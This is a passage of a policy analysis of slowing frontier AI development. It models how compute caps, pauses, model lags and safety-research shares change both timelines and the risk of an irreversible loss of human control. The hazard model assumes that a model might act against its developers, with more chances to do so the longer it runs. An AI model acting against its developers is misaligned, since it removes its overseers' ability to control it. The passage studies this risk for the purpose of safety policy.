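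## How far each measure slows progress

Models improve because developers use more compute, find better training methods and do more research, and AI now does a growing part of that research. A measure delays stronger models only if it restricts at least one of these, and developers can partly make up for a limit on one by relying more on the others.

### Compute, methods and labor

Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates that training compute grows about 3.5-fold a year, with spending rising about 2.6-fold and each dollar buying about 1.35 times as many operations as the year before.

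Better methods reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the reduction at several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more, though relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, isolates the effect of methods because everyone trains a small language model to the same standard on the same hardware. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. Methods that work on a small model may fail on a frontier one, though developers of large models have adopted at least one of them.

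Research labor is harder to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People still have to review the code, which has become a bottleneck. If AI made four-fifths of the work instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only five times faster. Anthropic expects that if AI eventually did all the work, the supply of compute would largely determine the pace of progress, which would make limits on compute more effective than they are now.

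A cap on training runs limits the compute used for any one model but still lets a company run many small experiments. Compute shares reduce the compute available for training, experiments and the AI assistants that researchers use. A model lag lowers the quality of AI labor but doesn't affect human labor or compute. Among the detailed designs for a halt, only MIRI's draft treaty also bans research into better methods from the start.

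### From research compute to dates

Gan combines compute and AI labor in one equation for the speed of progress:

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

F is the capability of the company's best model, K is the company's total compute, and x is the share of that compute it gives to capability research. φ(F) measures how productive research is when researchers can use a model of capability F. Because of the square root, four times as much research compute only doubles the speed of progress.

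Gan applies the equation to the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The example assumes that half of all compute goes to capability research, total compute doubles every six months, and φ is ten times higher at the end than at the start. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

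If compute doubles every six months, it quadruples in a year and its square root doubles. Leaving φ aside, the research a company has done by month t is then proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. At month 18 that is 1.83 units, the amount the whole stretch requires.

Suppose a regulator cuts capability research from 50% of compute to 7.7%. The company then has 6.5 times less compute for research, and the square root of 6.5 is about 2.5, so research goes about 2.5 times more slowly. With total compute growing, cumulative research after t months is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. The company finishes when this expression reaches about 4.66, at month 30 instead of month 18. Without growth in total compute, the cut would have lengthened those 18 months to about 46, so growth makes up for much of the cut.

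The result of this calculation does not depend on the size of φ, as long as the stretch would still take 18 months at full speed, because the slower company passes through the same levels of capability and gets the same help from its models at each one.

A short complete stop delays the final milestone less than a 7.7% limit does. Suppose the company does no capability research for the first 12 months while its compute keeps growing. It resumes with four times as much compute and works twice as fast as it would have at the start. It finishes when 2^(t/12) − 2 reaches 1.83, at about month 23. The first milestones after the stop arrive a year late, and the last arrives about five months late.

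This catch-up is the effect of an overhang, the stock of unused chips and ideas that builds up during a halt. *How to think about slowing AI* describes the same pattern without equations: after a temporary slowdown, progress may partly return to its old trend, so powerful AI comes later but its last stages go by faster. (Whether that makes the last stages more dangerous is a separate matter.)

Catch-up cancels even more time after a longer stop. By Gan's equation, if compute kept quadrupling every year during a three-year stop, the company would then cover the 18-month stretch in under four months, finishing only about 22 months late. The real catch-up would probably be slower, since the equation leaves out the months a single training run takes, and companies forbidden to train would probably buy fewer chips.

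A 12-month stop would delay progress by the full 12 months if the stock of chips did not grow in the meantime, so the time a halt gains depends heavily on chip production. The hardwired pause would keep the overhang small, while Plan A's extra data centers would enlarge it. A later stop also loses less time to catch-up, because less of the path remains for the extra chips to speed up. If the 12-month stop began at month 10, the delay would be about eight and a half months instead of five.

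These estimates assume that research speed grows with the square root of research compute. If speed were proportional to compute, the cut to 7.7% would delay the end by about 15 months. If it grew with the fourth root, the delay would be seven or eight months. Gan's model also leaves out the possibility that a company would respond to a limit on its research share by buying more chips to restore its speed.

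### How better methods erode a compute cap

A fixed cap on the size of training runs stops training compute from growing, but methods keep improving. Researchers call the product of compute and the efficiency of those methods "effective compute". If training compute grows 3.5-fold a year and methods become threefold to tenfold more efficient (taking "several-fold" to mean at least threefold), effective compute now grows about 10-fold to 35-fold a year. Under a cap at today's level, it would still grow threefold to tenfold a year, which is about half to two-thirds of the old pace measured in doublings. An advance that would have taken 18 months without the cap would take roughly 28 to 39.

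The limit in MIRI's draft treaty would weaken in the same way. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24 operations to train, five times what the treaty would allow. If better methods cut the operations needed by a factor of three each year, developers could train an equally capable model under the limit after about 18 months. With a factor of ten, they could do so after about eight months.

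A cap would probably slow the improvement of methods too, because some good ideas can only be shown to work in large experiments. But Anthropic expects a strong effect in the opposite direction. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company says its efficiency gains build on one another and predicts that Claude will eventually find new ones by itself.

A cap on pretraining alone would slow progress less. Developers judge pretraining by its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference in capability came from reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost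 three years later. A limit on OpenAI's pretraining in 2023 would therefore have slowed the company very little before late 2025.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes limiting the result of pretraining instead of the compute used. Developers would agree not to push loss and other measures past a set point until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Better pretraining methods can't weaken this limit, because they lower the loss and bring a company to the limit sooner.

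However, loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reasoning step by step, and companies measure it on different datasets. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing its loss curve, but warned that a limit based on loss would need to be combined with other measures. As Lorica explains, companies held at the limit would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. They could also use the wait to find better ways to train, building up an overhang of ideas.

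### AI's own contribution

The evidence on how much AI speeds up its own development is contradictory. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But Anthropic warns against reading these figures as a real-world speed-up in training, because they depend heavily on how much the starting code can be improved.

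In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also cites data from Google and OpenAI as grounds for doubt. On real work inside the companies, models could reliably finish only much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of those tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts implied.

A controlled test on the NanoGPT speedrun also found little improvement. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to beat the existing record, and the best two made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. Newer models have since come out, and contestants have spent two years optimizing the record, which leaves little room for easy gains.

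By contrast, METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The range is wide, from roughly 1.3 to 3 times, but METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi found this unsurprising and took it as a sign that fully automated research might be less than a year away. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had the greatest influence on its conclusions about risk.

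OpenAI's loss figures appear to show an even sharper acceleration. METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated the trend in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, using figures OpenAI published for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity, the form of loss OpenAI uses, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

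That jump is poor evidence of self-improvement, though. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research and a backlog of compute at once. If so, the jump is a real case of an overhang that arose without any regulation. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be a measurement artifact, which thezvi doubts. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted in December that two broader indices of capability show no such break.

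Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of its four metrics, starting around the time reasoning models appeared and companies began using much more reinforcement learning. The evidence best fits the view that AI has recently begun to make a real contribution to research, and that this contribution is larger at Anthropic than anyone has demonstrated elsewhere.

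How much AI speeds up research matters most for a model lag. In Gan's scenario, where better models make research ten times faster by the end, a nine-month lag would push the final milestone from month 18 to about month 25 or 26. The same lag would cause no delay if AI contributed nothing to research.

### Why delaying a release changes so little

Gan's equation does not include the release date, because researchers can use a finished but unreleased model to start on the next one.

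Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost a significant part of its lead as a result. But Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview throughout the delay, so they kept whatever productivity gain it gave them. In March the company polled 130 of them, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower.

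The same pattern appears in METR's estimate for Anthropic. According to thezvi, looking only at public models, one can argue that the pace never changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. Adding recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

If a company delays a model's release, it can do research on the chips that would have served customers, which could speed up the next model a little. But it also earns less and can buy fewer chips later, so a delay of a year or more might slow its progress noticeably. Tests that stop training or internal use slow research directly, but only for as long as the stop lasts, which was two weeks for most of OpenAI's pause.

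Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining also applies to development, but the company can continue experiments and reinforcement learning in the meantime. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside the company saw the original date, so outsiders can't confirm the delay.

### The measures in order of delay

The estimates below apply to an advance that would take 18 months at full speed. They come from Gan's equation and share its assumptions, except for those in the first row, the compute cap row and the last row.

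| Measure | What it restricts | Delay to the final milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Halt that also freezes training chips and research into methods | Compute, methods and labor | About as long as the halt lasts |
| Three-year stop while chips accumulate | Research compute, temporarily | About 22 months |
| Capability research limited to 5% of compute | Research compute | About 15 months |
| Fixed cap on training runs at today's size | Training compute | Roughly 10 to 20 months |
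| Capability research cut from 64% of compute to 15% | Research compute | About 9 months |
| Nine-month model lag | AI labor | 7 to 8 months, or none if AI adds nothing |
| One-year stop while chips accumulate | Research compute, temporarily | About 5 months |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before new models do research | AI labor | 2 to 4 months, or none if AI adds nothing |
| Release tests, capability restrictions, vetted access | None of the three directly | Close to zero |

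Larsen and Dean propose the cut from 64% to 15% and estimate that it would delay progress by about a year, which is reasonably close to the nine months given by the equation. The delay from the 5% limit shrinks from about 15 months to 10 if the compute set aside for safety also advances capabilities as much as the AI Futures Project assumes.

How much a cap on assessed risk slows progress depends on how productive safety research is, so its rank among the measures is not fixed. Gan sets the cap so that it delays capability milestones by at most 12 months if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. At half that productivity, the same cap delays them by 25 months, and at a quarter, by 52 months.

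## Whether the extra time reduces the danger

Delay makes AI safer only if something useful happens in the meantime. In his September essay, Amodei asks "what would you do with the extra time?" His answer is alignment work. He thinks this work made little sense in 2023, when studying a model was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but that today's models can teach researchers a great deal about how AI goes wrong. The public would also have time to debate how society should use the technology.

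Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, adds in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety work takes time at every stage, even if AIs do most of it. He thinks that people who oppose a slowdown while admitting that survival might require one are in effect planning to die in those scenarios. He especially wants the option to slow down if the evidence gets worse.

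Neither measures how much protection a month of safety research provides, and nobody else has measured it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, treats this safety productivity as an unknown and works out what follows from different values.

### Danger per month and danger per step

Gan's model has two sources of danger. State hazard is the danger of each month spent with a model of a given capability. A model that might act against its developers gets more chances to do so the longer they run it. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not how long the advance takes. Gan compares the two to mountaineering, where each day near the summit exposes climbers to cold and thin air, and each stretch of climbing risks a fall. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* credits the distinction to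 Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and notes that the philosopher Toby Ord calls step hazard transition risk.

Slowing AI development spreads the same capability gains over more months. This adds to state hazard, the danger that builds up with time spent at a given capability level, but doesn't change step hazard, the danger that comes with each advance. A pause suspends step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. Delay therefore increases the total danger unless something that accumulates with time, such as safety knowledge, outweighs the extra exposure.

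### Gan's hazard equation

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

- λ is the hazard, the rate per month at which catastrophe strikes if it has not struck already. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.
- F is capability, which runs from 0 (AI that fully automates coding) to 1 (AI that beats top experts at virtually everything).
- h(F) is the state hazard of a model at that level.
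- k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Multiplying it by dF/dt, the speed of progress, turns it into a monthly rate.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge. It reduces both hazards in the same proportion, and each 0.69 added to S halves them.

The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of λ over all the months, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability corresponds to an H of 1.386.

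In Gan's scenario, a company that spends its usual 5% of compute on safety adds 0.086 to S every month, which cuts all later hazard by 8.3%. Extra compute has sharply diminishing returns. Putting all compute into safety, 20 times the usual share, makes learning only 2.7 times faster.

The scenario covers the same 18 months as Gan's estimates of delay. At full speed, the hazard rises from about 0.005 to 1.2 a month, and three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. A month at the final rate would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe.

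### What one month is worth

Suppose the company stands still for a month at the very start, keeps up its usual safety research, and then continues exactly as it would have done. The month's research removes a fraction of about 0.086 of the hazard still ahead, which is 1.386. Waiting exposes everyone to one more month of the first model, which costs about 0.002:

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117

The month reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. Twelve such months lower it to 40%.

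That last figure is an assumption, though. It is the AI Futures Project's guess for good regulation, and Gan chose 0.086 to reproduce that guess when the regulation is a year's pause. The equation is more useful for showing how the value of a month's pause depends on when it happens. The value falls as development proceeds and turns negative just before month 16. From then on, the current model is so dangerous that pausing adds more risk than the research removes.

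The 75% is also the AI Futures Project's judgement, and it is high compared with the estimates Gan cites. Samotsvety Forecasting put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers found median estimates of 5% to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 10%, the same month of delay would lower it by less than one percentage point, which might still be worthwhile but would justify a much smaller sacrifice.

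### A year of safety research first

Gan's safest policy puts all compute into safety research for 12 months and then follows the full-speed path a year late. Since compute quadruples in that year, research that would have needed half of the compute without the delay needs only one-eighth. The other seven-eighths continues to go to safety.

This policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The 8% figure assumes that safety research is 0.69 times as productive as in the scenario, the lowest productivity at which the policy can keep the hazard under Gan's monthly limit. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the risk falls to 2%.

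Customers get no AI services for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the five-year value because compute and quality grow so fast that most of that value comes near the end. Another version starts with 7.5 months of safety research and then splits compute among all three uses. Customers then lose 4.1% of the five-year value and about half of the value from the first two years, and an 8% risk remains if safety research is as productive as assumed.

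The model assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months, but a company with no customers for 30 months could hardly pay for that growth. A government might have to pay instead. Slower growth would harm safety less than one might expect, because half of a company's compute produces about four-fifths as much learning as seven-eighths of it does.

The assumption that knowledge lasts matters more. The policy works because lessons from the first model protect people from all the later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end, safety research would have to be slightly more productive than the scenario assumes to keep the policy under the limit. Nobody knows how much of what researchers learn from today's models will apply to much stronger ones. Amodei's remark about bacteria implies that very little of what they learned from the models of 2023 would apply.

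### If safety research achieves little or nothing

Gan also asks what happens when safety research is much weaker than assumed. The table shows how many percentage points each rule adds to or subtracts from the risk, with the full-speed risk held at 75%. Every rule except the last delays progress by up to a year.

| Rule | Research as productive as assumed | A quarter as productive | Worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
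| Compute shares (25% for safety, 7.7% for capability research) | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
| 12-month pause, with all compute serving customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Risk cap | −10.5 | +24.5 | Impossible to meet |
| Model lag | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| Safety research on compute taken from customers, with no slowdown | −29.1 | −7.4 | 0 |

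Compute shares slow the company at every level of capability, including the last and most dangerous ones. If the safety research yields nothing useful, the extra months add state hazard without adding protection, so the risk rises by 5.4 points.

A model lag is worse because using old models slows researchers most when models have just improved quickly. In this scenario that happens near the end, so the lag adds its extra months when each one is most dangerous. The 16.8 points come from a 21-month lag, the length Gan needs to produce a year's delay. The nine-month lag that the AI Futures Project suggests would be milder.

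An early pause lowers the risk even if nobody learns anything from it. A 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points. The company spends the year with a fairly safe model, which adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. It then resumes with four times the compute and passes through the dangerous levels more quickly, which reduces the hazard by 0.201. The benefit disappears if the pause starts after about month 13, because the company then spends the pause with a model that is too dangerous. A pause that starts at month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points.

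Safety research probably has some value, and at a quarter of the assumed productivity, compute shares lower the risk by 15 points, while the model lag still raises it. Gan repeats the comparison under ten sets of assumptions, and rules that move compute into safety research early reduce the risk in every one. The model lag's effect ranges from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall. The lag does better if AI stays dangerous after it surpasses the top experts, because knowledge gained late then reduces the risk from that point on. In the main scenario, Gan stops counting risk once AI surpasses the top experts, which seems optimistic.

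### When catching up is itself dangerous

The 4.7 points come entirely from an overhang, which most writers on the subject regard as a danger. McAleese (2022) lists a hardware overhang among the factors that could increase AI risk in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, and Carlsmith worries that built-up progress could harm a civilization that has not adapted to it.

Whether catching up adds danger depends on how the monthly danger of development changes with its speed. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) models this danger as proportional to speed raised to some power. Gan's result assumes a power of 1. Doubling the speed then doubles the monthly danger for half as many months, so the total stays the same. If the power is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the monthly danger for half as many months, so the same advance is twice as dangerous overall.

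Nobody has measured the power, but it is plausibly above 1 because people need time between steps to notice what went wrong with the last one. At OpenAI, a warning sign went unheeded for weeks before the Hugging Face attack. If models had been advancing several times faster, they would have improved much more in those weeks. Gan's learn-first policy avoids this problem by restarting at the original speed and spending the extra compute on safety. A halt that expires without such a policy does not, so its designers need to either limit chips during the halt or control the pace of the restart.

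### Pausing early or late

In Gan's main scenario, the best time to pause is immediately. A twelve-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75% to 15% if research compute moves to safety during the pause and development then resumes at its old pace. Waiting could be better, though, because safety researchers may learn more from stronger models, and knowledge gained later has less time to go out of date.

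Gan finds that neither reason alone is enough to justify delaying the pause. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, an immediate pause is still best. If half of all safety knowledge is lost along the way, the best start moves to month 2, with a negligible gain. When both are true, the best start moves to month 9, and the pause lowers the risk by 48 points instead of 45. Waiting helps a little more in a slower takeoff. If the same advance takes 36 months and both conditions hold, the best start is month 26, and waiting until then gains about six points.

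Amodei's case for acting now rather than in 2023 rests on both reasons. It is persuasive about 2023, but someone could use the same argument in 2028 to dismiss the models of 2026 as bacteria. Gan's comparison limits that argument, because it implies that waiting makes sense only while the gain in later protection exceeds the danger already passed through plus the rising danger of standing still.

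Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, often favors a late pause. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), recommends moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. But Bostrom asks what is best for people alive today, who lose by waiting for AI's benefits. In a note at the head of the online version, he says he left the question of what timing would minimize existential risk for future work.

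A late pause also has to be timed precisely. Capability rises through the upper half of its range in the scenario's last three months, and nobody at the time would know which month they were in. With a limit of 0.15 on the monthly hazard and both of the conditions that favor waiting, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 work, a window of about ten weeks. Under those conditions, a regulator who pauses too early loses about three points of protection, while one who waits too long could lose nearly all of it, so uncertainty about the date is a good reason to start early.

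### Why a risk cap and a deadline can clash

A government may want to promise that AI will never exceed a certain level of danger and, because it fears being overtaken, that safety rules will not delay development by more than a year. Gan shows that it may be impossible to keep both promises.

The limit in the scenario is a hazard of 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% a month each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute devoted to safety, which adds up to at least 17 months. Development can last up to 30 months, made up of the 18 it takes at full speed and the 12 extra months the deadline allows.

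That leaves a small margin. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the same work takes 34 months, and no rule can keep both promises. Keeping both is impossible whenever productivity is below 0.57 of the assumed level. Gan's learn-first policy keeps both at 0.69 or above, and whether another policy could do so between 0.57 and 0.69 is an open question. If the full-speed risk is lower and the government tightens the cap in proportion, both thresholds stay the same.

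The government has to make its promises before it knows how productive safety research will be, and a cap can increase the risk. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed and the government leaves the cap unchanged, the company spends years with dangerous models just under the limit, and the total risk is 20 points higher than at full speed.

A monthly cap can also allow a high total risk. Thirty months at 0.049 a month would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. A limit on the total risk over the whole period would address the danger more directly, but it would conflict with a deadline in the same way.

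### The case that faster is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner challenge the idea that concern for humanity's survival favors slower technology. Suppose the danger at any moment depends only on which technologies exist. The total risk is then the danger at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, summed across levels, so moving faster through the dangerous levels lowers it. Stopping forever at a level that is even slightly dangerous makes catastrophe certain eventually. They add that a richer society is willing to give up more for safety, so growth leads people to spend on reducing the risk sooner. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

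Gan uses the same accounting but often reaches the opposite conclusion, because protection in Gan's model comes from months of research. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main case, it comes from better technology and greater wealth, which arrive sooner if progress is faster. They also give an example in which safeguards improve with time instead. Danger rises in proportion to technology but is divided by the square of the time elapsed. Humanity then has a chance of surviving forever if technology grows more slowly than in proportion to time, but catastrophe is certain if it grows faster.

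Progress on AI safety probably depends on both calendar time and AI capabilities. Laws, institutions and human researchers need time, while alignment research done by AIs improves as the AIs do. The more safety depends on research done by AIs, the stronger the case for speed, provided those AIs are trustworthy enough to do it.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, objects that if danger is low today but will peak very high, stagnation might be safer than rushing through the peak. By Gan's numbers, for example, a company could stay with the scenario's first model for about 49 years, learning nothing, before it had run as much risk as in 18 months at full speed. But it would still have the entire rise in danger ahead of it.

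Delaying AI also leaves other dangers in place. McAleese points out that a safe superintelligence could reduce most of the other threats to humanity, such as engineered pandemics. Delay therefore tends to lower the total risk if AI is the largest danger, and to raise it if the others together are larger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is mainly about speeding up technology in general, so it applies much less to slowing frontier AI while vaccines and other defenses continue to improve.

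### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

All these models assume that somebody knows the hazards. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) instead model a company scaling up a technology when nobody yet knows whether it is good or harmful. The company learns by scaling up, which is risky because nobody can undo it, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits. It is also keener than society to go ahead, because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

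Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a maximum scale for each date that the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The company may go more slowly, without a tax or a reward. They prove that no other rule gives society a better result in the worst case, whatever the company privately knows and however much more eager it is than society. The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose using only its own information. If the company then goes more slowly, it probably has a reason to be cautious, and that reason should worry society even more because society is less eager than the company.

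They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only rule with that guarantee that a regulator will still want to enforce later. Governments change their minds, so this is an advantage over a schedule fixed years ahead. The proofs still hold when the extra time lets people develop safeguards as well as learn about the danger.

A regulator with an adaptive limit can impose a halt by holding the limit flat until the evidence improves. The theorem counts against a limit that stays fixed regardless of what anyone learns, and it gives some support to designs such as Plan A, whose limit rises gradually. But it assumes that the regulator can stop the company exactly at the limit, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should set it.

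They do think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because people have since learned a great deal from more powerful models without significant harm. That is partly fair, but the lack of significant harm doesn't show that the risk was worth taking. They published this version in June 2026, the month before the attack on Hugging Face.

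## What rivals do when one side slows

The usual objection to slowing AI is that only careful developers would do it, leaving careless ones to build the most powerful AI. The risk depends on who slows down. A single company has several close rivals, while the United States as a whole is months ahead of China, whose developers owe part of their progress to American chips and models.

### One company

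In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index of AI benchmarks and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models that scored in between. If Anthropic stopped, another American company would take the lead before any Chinese one could. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gives the standard analysis that everyone may be safer if all the companies slow together, but a company that slows alone risks defeat.

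Amodei calls his partial answer the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

The record since September partly supports him. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that soon after Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too. But evaluators do little to slow a company down. The objection still holds for measures that do, since no rival did the same when OpenAI stopped part of its training in the summer.

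### How far behind China is

A coalition of democracies that slowed together would be in nearly the same position as the United States alone, because American companies have built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published an analysis of how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American models and methods to learn from. It also suspects that the true American lead is about two months longer than public release dates suggest, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

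The longer figure builds on work by the Institute for Progress. The top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation closes about half of that lead.

The first step looks sound. If a 16-fold advantage equals 13 months, effective compute is growing about 13-fold a year, which is within the 10-fold to 35-fold range implied by separate estimates of compute and methods. A year earlier, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, somewhat more than the roughly 11 months implied by the institute's figures. The estimate for distillation is shakier because it relies on a few published experiments, and ChinaTalk calls the evidence scarce.

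In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that most estimates of the gap look backward, measuring how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A government deciding whether it can safely slow down needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. That could be much longer than seven months if Chinese companies lose chips or access to American models.

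Some observers read the same history as a warning. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that China can close the gap quickly whenever American companies pull ahead. A joint assessment by the American and British governments later put K3 about six months behind in hacking, according to CFR, an American foreign policy think tank. China's record of catching up shows that it can follow quickly, but not how fast it would advance if no one were ahead.

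### What a follower gains from a leader

ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who meets less wind by riding close behind the leader. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is probably the largest part of this advantage. American companies now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, and a company that distills their models gets many of the solutions without the trial and error. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small DeepSeek model went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model.

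Distillation works less well when the student model is much smaller than the teacher. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a competition mathematics test, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. This roughly agrees with the Institute for Progress's estimate, which amounts to a fourfold increase in China's chips, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

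Followers can also copy ideas. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less compute. A company that knows a method works can avoid the failed attempts that led to it. But American companies also learn from Chinese ones, especially when the Chinese companies publish their models' weights. And even a company that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving its own models during that time.

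| Channel | What the follower saves | Would a later American release block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Much of the cost of reinforcement learning | Yes, until the release |
| Copying methods | Failed experiments | Partly, since ideas also spread through staff and gossip |
| Buying training tasks and data months later | Much of the price | Mostly no |
| Stealing secrets or weights | Research, or the whole training run | No |
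| Smuggling or renting American chips | Years of work on domestic chips | No |

Chinese developers do plenty of original work. Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that efficiency is much more central to research in Chinese laboratories, largely out of necessity. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. But original work doesn't obviously favor the side with fewer chips, because testing whether a method works at scale takes compute. Epoch AI thinks the companies with the most compute probably innovate faster.

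Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has forbidden his company to distill other companies' models. According to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, translated in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thinks distillation can keep closing the gap with the leader but will hardly ever let a company overtake it. He accepts that ByteDance is falling behind in the meantime. If more Chinese companies follow him, China will slow less when the United States does.

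### If the United States slows alone

One of the two kinds of American slowdown that ChinaTalk considers restricts what companies put into development, such as research compute or AI researchers. The US would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. Each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of compute would set the US back less than one might expect.

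The Institute for Progress's figures provide a rough check on ChinaTalk's conclusion. If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months, each halving of American research compute should eventually shorten the lead by a little over three months. Larsen and Dean's cut, from 64% of compute to 15%, would shorten it by nearly seven months, about the entire lead seen in public releases. The AI Futures Project's limit of 5% would shorten it by about 12. In practice China would gain less, because it would have less to copy as it caught up. Even so, ChinaTalk's conclusion seems sound for mild limits but doubtful for the strictest ones, unless China loses compute too.

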